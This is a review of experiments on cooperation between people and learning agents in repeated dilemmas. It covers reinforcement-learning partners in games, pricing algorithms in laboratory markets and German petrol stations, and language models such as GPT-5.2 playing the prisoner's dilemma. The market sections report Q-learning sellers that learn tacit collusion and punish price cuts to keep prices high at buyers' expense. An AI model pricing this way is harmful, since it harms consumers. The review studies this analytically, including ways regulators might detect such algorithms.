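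But very different behaviour can produce the same score, so the score is neither a cooperation rate nor a mutual cooperation rate. A person who always cooperated with an agent that always defected would score 3, which is above both medians. A pair with a score of 2.7 could have cooperated mutually in anywhere from 0% to 57% of turns.

It is also unclear whether the DQN's advantage came from the agent or from the people playing with it. In the researchers' regression, which assumes that the algorithm has the same effect in both games, pairs with a DQN scored 0.47 points higher than pairs with PPO. This difference could have arisen solely because the DQN cooperated 47 percentage points more often than PPO, or solely because people cooperated about 24 percentage points more often with the DQN than with PPO.

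The effect of the algorithm differed strongly between the two games, but Schelble and colleagues do not report separate averages for the six combinations of game and algorithm. The DQN's advantage might come mainly from Hawk-Dove, so the experiment does not show that a DQN is the best of the three partners in a prisoner's dilemma.

### An agent without a dilemma

If "global performance" means the sum of both players' payoffs, the agent in the prisoner's dilemma did best by always cooperating. The payoffs add up to −2 if both players cooperate, −3 if one does and −4 if neither does, so the agent raised the total by 1 whenever it cooperated, whatever the person did. It therefore faced no dilemma and did not need to learn reciprocity.

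In Hawk-Dove the total is 0 unless both players attack, in which case it is −4. The agent therefore had a strong reason to stay peaceful against an attacker, but gained nothing by staying peaceful with a peaceful person. It could exploit a peaceful person without lowering its own reward, and the turn would still score 3 for cooperation.

Schelble and colleagues suspect that pairs scored higher in Hawk-Dove because of the game's framing, but acknowledge they can't be certain. They changed the story and the payoffs together, and the payoffs alone could explain the result. Two selfish strangers playing once would always defect in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas Hawk-Dove has an equilibrium in which each stays peaceful half the time.

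The agents also had little time to learn from people. The researchers do not report how much training the agents had before the experiment or whether they kept learning during it. If they started from scratch, thirty turns was probably far too few. Bertrand and colleagues' deep Q-network, trained against itself, needed about 6,000 steps to settle on win-stay, lose-shift, even with payoffs much more favourable to cooperation. If the agents had already finished learning, the differences between them reflect their earlier training as well as the algorithm. Schelble and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the DQN did better because DQNs generally converge more fully, and that in such simple games they need about as much training time as the other two algorithms.

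Scores showed no clear sign of learning over the three games. The researchers found no significant differences in improvement between algorithms or between games, so scores may have risen by a similar amount in every group or stayed flat. An average over thirty turns does not show whether cooperation came in one long spell or many short ones, so the experiment did not measure how long cooperation lasted.

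Schelble and colleagues observed only pairs made up of a person and an agent. The nearest comparison for agent pairs is the simulation by Foerster and colleagues, in which independent learners with the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs ended up both defecting almost all the time. But those agents were trying to raise their own payoffs. Two agents that each tried to raise the joint payoff would both have reason to cooperate, and might well do better together than either would with a person. Comparing the two studies would therefore mostly show the effect of the reward, not of the human partner.

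### Coins

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*, used a richer game and stated exactly what their agents were trained to maximise. The game, Coins, has the same rules as the Coin Game in which Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA. Two players of different colours move around a small room where coins of both colours appear at random. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

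In the matches with people, the room had 11 by 11 squares and each match lasted 300 steps, or one minute. About 18 coins would appear in that time, half in each colour. If the players are equally fast and collect every coin they are willing to take, their expected scores are roughly as follows.

| | Partner takes only its own colour | Partner takes every coin |
|---|---|---|
| **Player takes only its own colour** | 9, 9 | −4.5, 13.5 |
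| **Player takes every coin** | 13.5, −4.5 | 0, 0 |

These scores form a prisoner's dilemma, but players can take some of their partner's coins and leave others, and can change their behaviour at any point during the minute, rather than choosing once between the two rows. Their scores also depend on skill, since a player who tries to cooperate but moves clumsily collects few coins.

The researchers controlled how much each agent cared about its partner's score with an angle, θ, which they call its Social Value Orientation. The agent learned to maximise

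U = r · cos θ + r′ · sin θ,

where r is its own reward and r′ is its partner's. With θ = 0°, the agent counts only its own reward. With θ = 45°, it counts both equally. Taking a coin of the partner's colour adds cos θ − 2 sin θ to U, which is positive when θ is below about 27° and negative above that. The selfish agents, at 0°, gained 1 from each such coin. The prosocial agents, at 45°, lost about 0.7, so they had reason to leave the partner's coins alone even if the partner never returned the favour.

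Each type of agent trained for 50 million steps against a copy of itself, using advantage actor-critic. In this policy-gradient method, the agent learns to estimate how much reward to expect and reinforces moves that turn out better than the estimate. Pairs of selfish agents quickly learned to collect coins but never learned to leave each other's coins alone, and their combined score stayed around zero, the value for mutual defection in the table. Pairs of prosocial agents learned more slowly and picked up fewer coins, but they learned to avoid coins of their partner's colour, and their combined score rose markedly.

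For the matches with people, the researchers also made a "trembling" version of each agent, which replaced half of its moves with random ones. This gave them four agents: steady selfish, trembling selfish, steady prosocial and trembling prosocial.

### Which agents people preferred

The participants were 501 US residents recruited through Prolific. In the first two studies, each person played twelve one-minute matches, three with each agent. After every match, they rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the agent was, and after every two matches they said which of the two agents they preferred. In the third study, each person played one match with an agent and then chose whether to play the next with the same agent or alone.

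The first study used the rules above. The other two added 2 points to both players' rewards for every coin collected, so that nobody could lose points. The dilemma stays the same as long as someone picks up every coin, because under both sets of rules, a player who takes the partner's coin instead of leaving it for the partner gets 1 point more and the partner gets 3 fewer.

People preferred the prosocial agents to the selfish ones in all three studies. To find out why, McKee and colleagues compared how well three kinds of information predicted people's preferences. The last three columns give the percentage of variation each explained. They calculated these percentages differently in the third study, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

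| Study | Participants | Measure of preference | Which agents they played | Their own score | Perceived warmth and competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | Stated preference | 36 | 36 | 44 |
| 2 | 99 | Stated preference | 40 | 21 | 50 |
| 3 | 301 | Choice to play again | 19 | 10 | 24 |

People tended to prefer agents they had scored more with, but their impressions of the agents predicted their preferences better than their scores did. Warmth mattered most among these impressions, and it remained a significant predictor in every study after the researchers controlled for the person's score. In the third study, each additional point of warmth on the five-point scale about doubled the odds that a person would choose to play with the agent again.

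This doesn't prove that perceived warmth causes the preference, since someone who enjoyed a match might both rate the agent as warm and want to play with it again. The evidence for the effect of the agents' design is stronger, because the researchers set θ themselves and, in the third study, assigned agents at random. In that study, people rated the prosocial agents 3.1 out of 5 for warmth on average, compared with 1.8 for the selfish ones.

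Surprisingly, people in the first two studies preferred agents they considered less competent, and they favoured the trembling selfish agent over the steady one. Lost points do not fully explain this preference. A skilful selfish agent does make the person lose more points, because it reaches more of their coins, but the preference persisted after the researchers controlled for score. The researchers suggest that participants may have treated the game as a contest and seen selfishness as a form of competence. In the third study, perceived competence did not significantly affect the choice to play again.

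### Cooperation, exploitation and the choice to stay

The studies measured people's preferences in more detail than their cooperation. The researchers do not report how many of the agents' coins people took, or how much people scored with each agent. The average bonus in the first study, $7.43 at 10 cents a point, suggests a score of about 6 points a match. But the bonuses in the second study and the reported difference in scores between the studies suggest only about 1 point. The two estimates may differ because negative scores did not reduce the bonus. Mutual restraint would earn each player up to 9 points.

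Participants' comments provide some evidence about exploitation. Several felt guilty about prosocial agents, and one wrote of an agent that had been too nice, "It made me feel bad so I tried not to take many points". Another admitted stealing coins from an agent because it was easy, and felt bad about it. The selfish agents provoked anger. McKee and colleagues contrast the guilt with earlier evidence that people are keen to exploit benevolent AI. A few comments are not enough to establish how common guilt was or whether it changed behaviour, since people may feel guilty and still take the coins.

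The experiment included mixed pairs and, during training, agent pairs, but no human pairs. The totals below, calculated from the rough payoff table, give an idea of how mixed and agent pairs would compare, although the actual agents collected coins less efficiently. Two selfish agents score about 0 in total. If a person who leaves the partner's coins alone replaces one of them, the total rises to 9, but the agent gets 13.5 points and the person loses 4.5. Two fully efficient prosocial agents score 18 in total. A person who replaces one of them cannot raise that total and may be tempted to take the agent's coins, which would lower it. Whether a mixed pair cooperates more than an agent pair therefore depends on the agent's θ.

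In most experiments on repeated dilemmas, participants cannot leave a partner before the match ends. The third study examined whether people chose to stay with theirs. Outside the laboratory, people can often stop dealing with a program they dislike, so cooperation lasts only as long as they are willing to continue. McKee and colleagues found that people were more likely to stay with the prosocial agents. But choosing to play one more minute-long match does not measure durable cooperation. Some people may have stayed because the agent was easy to exploit, although the effect of warmth after controlling for score suggests this was not the only reason.

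### Experiments since 2023

Since 2023, few experiments have had people play a repeated dilemma with a deep reinforcement-learning agent. The strongest experiment with any reinforcement-learning partner is by Blonski and colleagues, whose learner used a table instead of a neural network. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is simple enough for a table, but a neural network is more useful in games like Coins, where the players can be in a vast number of positions.

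The closest recent experiment with a deep Q-network (DQN) involved bargaining. In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 129 people played 547 games. Each person could play one match with each of five agents: a DQN trained by self-play, two agents chosen for high individual earnings, one chosen for high joint earnings and one chosen for fairness. The researchers also observed human pairs. The competitive agents produced the lowest joint earnings with people, while the best mixed pairs earned about as much jointly as human pairs. As in the experiments by Schelble and colleagues and by McKee and colleagues, the results depended heavily on what the designers had selected or trained the agent to do. But bargaining tests whether two players can agree on a division, so this experiment doesn't show whether people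 and agents would keep cooperating when each is tempted to defect.

Other researchers have used deep reinforcement learning to organise cooperation among people without making the agent a player. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a "social planner" that recommended which members of a group should be connected to each other. By the end of the game, the average cooperation rate was 77.7% in groups with the planner and 42.8% in groups whose connections never changed. The planner moved defectors into small neighbourhoods and encouraged them to cooperate, rather than isolating them.

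People may dislike an agent even when it improves their group's outcome. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), a trained agent managed a resource that groups of people shared. The agent generated a large surplus, but participants clearly preferred a baseline mechanism, which they considered fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation. The participants who played Coins also judged agents on more than their results.

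Many tests of deep reinforcement-learning agents as partners use games in which both players receive the same score, so neither can gain by exploiting the other, though they may misunderstand each other. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), for example, people played three four-minute rounds with different trained agents, and the researchers recorded the team's score and the participants' ratings of their partners.

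Researchers studying social dilemmas have meanwhile turned to language models. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports an experiment with 1,152 participants. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a chatbot.

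## Learning algorithms and people in markets

Sellers cooperate by keeping prices high, at their customers' expense. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers do it without communicating. The evidence on people and algorithms comes mainly from laboratory markets and German petrol stations, and it covers pairs of people, pairs of algorithms, and mixed pairs.

### Why a high price is cooperation

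In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) used a market with 60 simulated buyers. In each round, every buyer wants one unit and will pay up to 4 for it. Sellers have no costs and choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Buyers go to the cheapest seller, and sellers tied for the lowest price share them equally. The table shows the earnings of two sellers who choose between prices of 4 and 3.

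| | Rival charges 4 | Rival charges 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges 4** | 120, 120 | 0, 180 |
| **Seller charges 3** | 180, 0 | 90, 90 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 180, R = 120, P = 90 and S = 0. Sellers also have a reason to undercut each other at the lower price of 3, because a seller who drops to 2 earns 120 instead of 90. Werner's competitive benchmark is a price of 1, at which two sellers earn 30 each.

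The buyers pay 240 in total when both sellers charge 4 and 60 when both charge 1. The sellers' extra 180 comes entirely from the buyers, so cooperation in this market creates no value. In most real markets it would destroy some value, because some customers would stop buying at the higher price.

If the rival would respond to a price cut by charging 1 forever, cooperation is worthwhile when δ is at least (180 − 120)/(180 − 30) = 0.40. With three sellers, each earns 80 at the high price and 20 at the competitive one, so the threshold rises to 0.625. Werner set δ at 0.95, well above both thresholds.

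### How the algorithms learned to set prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that, in simulations without people, Q-learning sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. The algorithms punished price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returned to cooperation. Schildknecht (2026) rewrote the original program in another language and confirmed both results in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*.

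Werner's algorithms also used Q-learning. Each had its own table and based its price on every seller's price in the last round, so the table had 216 entries with two sellers and 1,296 with three. The algorithms trained against each other until their highest-valued prices had not changed for 100,000 rounds. Werner tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, with 1,000 simulated markets for each combination at each market size.

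From these, Werner chose one algorithm per market size to play against people. He favoured algorithms with high expected profits across all possible situations and penalised those that did not respond to their rivals in the most profitable way. The participants therefore faced an exceptionally successful algorithm rather than a typical one, and it did not keep learning as they played.

The chosen algorithm played a version of win-stay, lose-shift. It charged 4 if all sellers had charged 4 in the last round or all had charged 1, and otherwise it charged 1. (The three-seller version differed in a few rare situations.)

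### Prices with two and three sellers

Werner recruited 313 participants from the University of Düsseldorf's subject pool for online sessions in 2021. They played three matches of 25, 17 and 11 rounds, with different people in each. In mixed markets, participants knew which sellers were algorithms, and each algorithm's profits went to another participant who made no decisions. These payments may have reduced the machine penalty, since exploiting the algorithm took money from a person.

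The table gives average market prices over all three matches. Prices for algorithm-only markets come from 1,000 simulated markets with the same learning settings as the chosen algorithm.

| Sellers | Two-seller market | Three-seller market |
|---|---|---|
| Only people | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One algorithm, the rest people | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two algorithms and one person | – | 2.48 |
| Only algorithms | 3.97 | 2.26 |

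With two sellers, mixed pairs charged about as much as human pairs, while agent pairs charged almost the highest price buyers would accept. People improved with practice, from an average of 2.14 in the first match to 2.84 in the third, but remained well below the algorithms. They also did not catch up in another experiment with six matches.

Adding a third seller lowered prices more among algorithms than among people. By the third match, markets with three people had an average price of 2.40, which was not significantly different from the average with three algorithms. Markets with two people and one algorithm were the most competitive. Their average price was lower than that of markets with three people, but the evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.07), with only seven independent groups of each kind.

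### How people responded to the algorithm

The average price in mixed pairs was 2.61, but outcomes differed greatly between pairs. Werner estimated people's strategies in the third match of the two-seller market and found three groups. The last two columns show what each strategy would earn per round, calculated from the algorithm's rule and assuming nobody makes a mistake.

| Person's strategy | Share of people | Person earns | Algorithm earns |
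|---|---|---|---|
| Always charge 4 | 61% | 120 | 120 |
| Charge 3 when the algorithm charges 4, and 1 when it charges 1 | 29% | 105 | 15 |
| Always charge 1 | 10% | 45 | 15 |

The second group repeatedly waited for the algorithm to return to the high price and then undercut it. They earned 15 points a round less than they would have by cooperating, but the algorithm earned 105 less. In markets with two algorithms and one person, a person who uses this strategy averages 100 points a round, compared with 80 from cooperating. Even so, only 29% of people used it in those markets, while 48% always charged 4.

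Werner reports average prices rather than how long each spell of high prices lasted. The estimated strategies suggest that cooperation in mixed pairs tended either to continue for most of the match or to break down every second round. A single price cut could also do lasting damage to cooperation, because the algorithm then charges 1 until all sellers have charged 1 in the same round. A person who goes straight back to 4 therefore sells nothing.

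This rule also helps explain the low prices with two people and one algorithm. Both people had to charge 1 in the same round to bring the algorithm back to 4, and then both had to raise their prices at the same time as it did. Most never managed this and settled on always charging 1.

Werner concludes that firms in two-seller markets have a clear incentive to adopt such algorithms. The case for adopting one is weaker if the other firm does not. With the mix of strategies in the table, the algorithm would average about 79 points a round and the person about 108. Two people in their third match earned roughly 85 each, so a lone adopter might gain nothing. If firms decline to adopt algorithms for this reason, experiments that assign algorithms to them could exaggerate the danger to buyers. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* and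 let participants decide whether to use a collusive algorithm.

### A seller with a pre-programmed strategy

*Hybrid Collusion* (Normann and Sternberg, 2021; final version published in 2023) found that markets with three sellers were significantly more collusive when one seller used a program than when all three were people. The program played a form of tit-for-tat that the researchers had written, so it did not learn. Whether participants knew that they faced a program made no difference.

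Werner found the opposite effect with the same number of sellers, which suggests that the algorithm's strategy matters more than whether an algorithm is present. Tit-for-tat may be easier for people to work with because it rewards a return to high prices without first requiring everyone to charge the lowest price. But Normann and Sternberg also used a simpler market and did not observe markets with only algorithms.

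### German petrol stations

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually cannot see whether a person or an algorithm sets a price. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, worked around this in Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority and pricing software became widely available in 2017.

Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain the method in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team looked for sudden changes in four habits at each station:

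- how many times a day it changed its price
- how quickly it reacted to competitors
- how strongly it responded to crude oil prices
- how strongly it responded to local weather

They classified a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these habits came within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopted the software might have raised their margins anyway, for example because they had better managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can make adoption cheaper for all its stations, but its decision to do so should not depend on conditions at any one of them. Using this method, the researchers estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. Only stations with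 local competitors benefited. If the software had merely predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too.

A 2021 draft of the study compares three kinds of two-station market. People compete with people if neither station has adopted an algorithm, a person competes with an algorithm if one has, and two algorithms compete if both have. Margins did not change when only one station adopted. They rose when both did, and the published version extends this result to markets with three stations. Clark and Ershov put the increase at almost 40%, while the Marketing Science Institute gave 30% in its notice of a talk by Ershov (MSI, 2024).

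The pattern for two stations matches Werner's experiment, in which one algorithm left prices about the same and two raised them. Mistakes in identifying adopters probably don't explain the pattern. If the method missed some adopters, some markets classed as mixed had two algorithms, which should have made margins in mixed markets look higher than they were. If it wrongly counted some stations as adopters, the true effect of full adoption is probably larger than the estimate.

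The evidence that the algorithms learned to cooperate is less direct. According to the draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, as one would expect if it needed time to learn. Stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. However, the researchers could not observe which software a station used or how it worked. Two stations with the same supplier might have coordinated through that supplier, without either algorithm learning to cooperate.

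Competition law in most countries does not prohibit a firm from adopting such software on its own, because enforcement focuses on communication between competitors. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing algorithms in simulated markets and flag those that punish price cuts to keep prices high, and such a test would flag Werner's algorithm.

### Sharing the electricity supply

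Cooperation in a market can also reduce costs. In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026) simulated households whose agents decide when to run appliances. Electricity costs more when many appliances run at once, but each household has a preferred time to run them.

In their simplest example, two households want to run the same appliance at the same time. If both do so, each pays $500. If one moves to a cheaper period, each pays $250, but the one that moves also bears inconvenience worth $300. The total falls from $1,000 to $800, but each household wants the other to move. They could solve this by taking turns, for an average of $400 each.

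Learning agents that minimised only their own household's costs did not reliably find such solutions. In more realistic simulations with six households, the highest daily cost was more than twice as high as under a centrally calculated optimum. The researchers then gave agents an extra reward for accepting a cost that helped others, but only if their own costs and everyone's average costs were both lower than usual. With this reward, two agents learned to take turns.

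Perera and colleagues studied partial adoption with a mathematical model in which successful strategies spread through two populations. Only one population received the extra reward. Both ended up with lower costs than if neither had received it, but the non-adopters sometimes benefited more, because adopters were more likely to move first.

The size of this advantage depends on δ. Suppose running both appliances together costs each household 1 per round, and if only one household moves, it pays 1.5 and the other pays nothing. The table gives each household's average cost if they take turns, with later rounds weighted by δ.

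| δ | Household that moves first | Household that moves second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Both have a lower cost than the 1 they would have without cooperation, but at δ = 0.60 the household that moves second gets most of the benefit. Although the title refers to humans, the study had no human participants. The non-adopters were also simulated, so the results do not show whether real households would take turns or take advantage of their neighbours.

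### Why some learners collude and others defect

Werner's study differs in its payoffs, length of training and agents' memory from the work that found independent learners end in mutual defection. The results may therefore be compatible, even though Werner's algorithms also did not account for their rivals' learning.

The payoffs determine whether win-stay, lose-shift can be stable. The threshold for stability is (T − R)/(R − P), where P is now the profit when every seller charges 1.

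| Agents | Threshold for win-stay, lose-shift | δ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues' policy-gradient pairs | 1.00 | 0.96 | Nearly constant mutual defection |
| Werner's two sellers | 0.67 | 0.95 | Average price of 3.97 |
| Werner's three sellers | 1.67 | 0.95 | Average price of 2.26 |

Werner's two-seller market is the only one of the three in which the strategy can be stable. With three sellers, 53% of the algorithms across all the learning settings ended up always charging the competitive price. Some groups of three sustained higher prices, often with punishments that lasted more than one round.

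Werner's algorithms also had far more time to explore. With the settings chosen for two sellers, the chance of trying a random price would fall below 1% only after about 460 million rounds. In Kasberger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold and δ, the baseline agents stopped exploring far sooner and cooperated much less. In their other games, however, longer exploration increased cooperation only when the payoffs and δ were favourable enough.

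Agents need some memory of their rivals' behaviour to punish a price cut. Werner's sellers had this memory, but Perera and colleagues' agents saw only the day's electricity price table, so they could not respond to what another household had done the day before. Memory is not enough, however, because Foerster and colleagues' agents also remembered the last round. The learning method matters too, because Q-learners can escape mutual defection more easily than policy-gradient agents.

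A real firm could not wait hundreds of millions of rounds for an algorithm to learn from its customers. Werner expects firms to train such algorithms in simulated markets first, but what the algorithms learn there may not work against new rivals. Among the most successful algorithms for three sellers, about half used longer punishments, and most of these each followed a price sequence that appeared in no other simulation. When Werner tested some of these algorithms with people, prices were lower than with win-stay, lose-shift, even though people would have earned the most by cooperating.

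## Language-model agents in repeated dilemmas with people and with each other

Developers train a language-model agent first to predict text and then, by reinforcement learning, to do tasks such as following instructions and writing code, so it hasn't learned the game from its payoffs. Before each move, the experimenters' software sends the model the rules, the payoffs and a record of earlier rounds, and the model replies with its choice. Its weights stay the same throughout the match, so it adapts to its partner only through this text. Weis and colleagues' agents also adapted within a match with frozen weights, but they had practised the game for 60 million rounds, whereas a language model's exposure to the game comes mostly from descriptions in its training text.

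The model can therefore cooperate from the first round, without the long exploration that a Q-learning agent needs. Its only information about its partner is what the text contains. Its behavior can also differ from that of a program trained only to raise its own payoff. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), language models often settled into mutual cooperation with highly cooperative strategies. Lerer and Peysakhovich's selfish learner, by contrast, came to exploit such strategies.

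### One conversation before the match

Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play seven matches each in Lancaster and Birmingham between March and June 2026. Of these, 180 played GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, and knew that it was an AI chatbot. The other 54 played each other. The payoffs were T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0, and δ was 0.8, above both the grim-trigger threshold (0.35) and the risk threshold (0.65). Matches averaged about 4.3 rounds, slightly fewer than the five expected at this δ. The researchers reset the model before every match, so it had no record of earlier ones, but participants could learn how it tended to play.

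One group of participants could chat freely with the model for up to three minutes before the first round, another could chat before every round, and a third couldn't chat at all. The people who played each other chatted before every round. All figures except the number of participants are percentages.

| Partner and chat | Participants | Person cooperates | Both cooperate | Both cooperate, first three matches | Both cooperate, last three matches |
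|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 34.3 | 52.2 |
| GPT-5.2, one chat | 72 | 84.1 | 81.2 | 79.1 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.2, chat every round | 54 | 84.7 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 82.3 |
| Person, chat every round | 54 | 76.3 | 69.0 | 65.1 | 69.9 |

A single conversation with GPT-5.2 raised people's cooperation by 35 percentage points, and chatting before every round added less than one more point. The group that played GPT-5.2 without chat was in Birmingham and the two groups that chatted were in Lancaster, but the change of laboratory is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

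Without chat, many people seem to have misjudged GPT-5.2, which opened with cooperation in at least 98% of matches and usually retaliated against defection. Against a partner who plays grim trigger, a person can expect 150 points from always cooperating and 105 from always defecting, a difference of £3.60 if that match counts for payment. Cooperation is worthwhile even if the chance of meeting such a partner is only 27%. Yet an estimated 40% of people always defected. Mutual cooperation rose from 34% to 52% over the session, so people slowly learned some of what they could have found out at the start by chatting with the model. In 98% of the conversations before a match, GPT-5.2 stated a rule for how it would play, most often tit-for-tat.

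Repeated chat seems to matter more between people than between people and GPT-5.2. In an earlier experiment between people with the same payoffs and δ, it raised cooperation by 11 points compared with a single chat. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people had less need to renegotiate with GPT-5.2 because it rarely defected first. But in the earlier experiment, the computer also reversed one move in ten, which gave people more misunderstandings to clear up.

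### GPT-5.2 compared with a human partner

With chat before every round, people cooperated 8 points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, but the difference was borderline (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three matches. There was therefore no sign of a machine penalty, even though participants knew they were playing a machine. The gap in mutual cooperation was larger, at 14 points, because either player in a human pair might defect, whereas GPT-5.2 rarely defected first.

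The two groups differed in more than their partners. The human pairs played in Birmingham and had 40 seconds for each chat, while the mixed pairs played in Lancaster and had 120. There were also no human pairs without chat, so the experiment can't show whether conversation removed a penalty or there was none. Labels have affected cooperation with other language models. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play 50 rounds with GPT-4 Turbo under each of three descriptions: a person, a rule-based program and a language model. The description affected most of their measures of cooperation, even though the partner was always the same model.

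Anwar and Georgalos also provide some evidence on whether cooperation lasts. In mixed pairs, cooperation broke down in 64% of matches without chat, 27% after one chat and 32% with chat before every round. The person defected first in most of the matches where cooperation broke down, including nearly all of those without chat.

These figures appear to include matches in which the person defected in the first round, so cooperation never began. If so, the first-round cooperation rates imply that when the person cooperated in the first round, cooperation later broke down in about 38% of matches without chat, 20% after one chat and 23% with chat before every round. Conversation therefore seems to have helped cooperation last as well as start.

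The researchers don't report breakdowns for human pairs, but they do report the share of rounds that came after a defection in the same match. With chat before every round, this share was 28.5% in human pairs and 16.1% in mixed pairs. This suggests that cooperation lasted longer with GPT-5.2, but some of the gap must come from the first round, when 83% of people cooperated with a person and 89% with the model. In a human pair, both people had to cooperate for the match to start without a defection. In the last three matches, the shares were closer, at 19.3% in human pairs and 14.8% in mixed pairs.

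### Reciprocity, promises and threats

The researchers estimated which strategies people used, as a percentage of participants. "Two-round punishment" means responding to a defection by defecting for two rounds.

| Partner and chat | Always defect | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift | Two-round punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 40 | 6 | 9 | 40 | 5 | 0 |
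| GPT-5.2, one chat | 2 | 14 | 8 | 56 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2, chat every round | 6 | 40 | 0 | 12 | 21 | 21 |
| Person, chat every round | 5 | 15 | 40 | 28 | 8 | 5 |

Anwar and Georgalos conclude that, when people can chat before every round, they tend to reciprocate with a person but cooperate unconditionally with the AI. The drop in tit-for-tat with the AI is clear, but the rise in unconditional cooperation is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 52, and more than half of the people who played GPT-5.2 still used a strategy that punishes defection. When nobody defects, unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat produce the same moves, so the two strategies are hard to tell apart.

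The researchers also report that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. The threat result mainly describes GPT-5.2, which often forgave a defection it had threatened to punish. In the researchers' counts for games with chat before every round, the model threatened punishment in about 544 conversations and participants did so in about 14. Of the 108 threats the researchers could check against what happened next, at least 94 therefore came from GPT-5.2.

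The model was harsher without chat, when it almost always retaliated, for 2.4 rounds on average, and usually continued until the match ended. A model with the same weights can therefore be strict or lenient depending on the text it receives.

### Fair, selfish and altruistic agents

Participants in the experiment in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (1,152 people) played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and knew that the partner would change. They exchanged two sets of messages with the partner before each choice. Because the games were not repeated with the same partner, the results concern how to win a stranger's cooperation and don't address how to maintain it.

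The researchers gave the language-model agents one of three personas. A selfish agent pursued its own payoff, a cooperative agent tried to help its partner, and a fair agent balanced its own interest against the joint interest while slightly favouring its own. Participants knew whether they were playing a person or a machine. They cooperated about as much with fair agents as with people, but significantly less with selfish or cooperative agents. The main results were the same when the researchers didn't disclose whether the partner was a person or a machine.

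Participants still showed some signs of the machine penalty with the fair agents. They agreed to cooperate with them more often than with other people, but also broke those agreements more often. These differences roughly offset each other, so overall they cooperated with the agents about as often as with people.

Of the three personas, people cooperated most with the fair agents, which occasionally broke their promises. The cooperative agents always kept theirs. The personas differed in other ways too, so this doesn't show that breaking promises helps. A participant could exploit a cooperative agent without consequences, since the two would never meet again. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, and its partners still cooperated often after a conversation, perhaps because it could retaliate in the next round. An agent that meets its partner repeatedly may not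 need to be unreliable to avoid exploitation.

### Pairs of language models

The broadest recent test of agent pairs comes from Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each model played every other model and its own copy in four games:

- the prisoner's dilemma, with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0
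- a public goods game, in which three players decide whether to pay into a shared pool
- the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers are tempted to undercut each other
- a trust game, in which one player invests and the other decides whether to share the returns

The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and gave the moves neutral labels. In the repeated version, δ was 0.8 and the models saw only the last three rounds. The researchers ran 15 rounds and weighted later ones less, according to δ.

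They also tested three other arrangements. In one, agents changed partners every round and saw the new partner's record. In another, both players could delegate their moves to a mediator, a program whose rules they knew in advance. In the third, the players could sign a contract that moved points between them depending on their moves. The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

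A binding contract, unlike cheap talk, can remove the dilemma. Suppose that anyone who defects must give the other player 2 points. Against a cooperator, a player now gets 2 for cooperating and 3 − 2 = 1 for defecting. Against a defector, a player gets 0 + 2 = 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, because the transfers cancel out when both defect. Cooperation is therefore the better move in both cases.

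The average payoff in this prisoner's dilemma equals 1 plus the share of cooperative choices, so subtracting 1 gives the cooperation rate. The last column gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, averaged over the four games.

| Arrangement | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Share of possible gain, all four games |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 10% | 7% |
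| Repeated with the same partner | 77% | 59% |
| New partner every round, partner's record shown | 41% | 32% |
| The same, with the records of earlier partners | 36% | 23% |
| Mediator | 83% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 80% |

Foerster and colleagues' independent learners almost always defected in an equivalent game, even with δ at 0.96. The language models cooperated in 77% of choices at a lower δ, so mutual defection is not inevitable for two self-interested programs in this game. The models had the advantage of knowing the payoffs and rules, and did not have to discover reciprocity by trial and error. Repetition was less effective with more players, achieving only about a third of the possible gain in the three-player public goods game.

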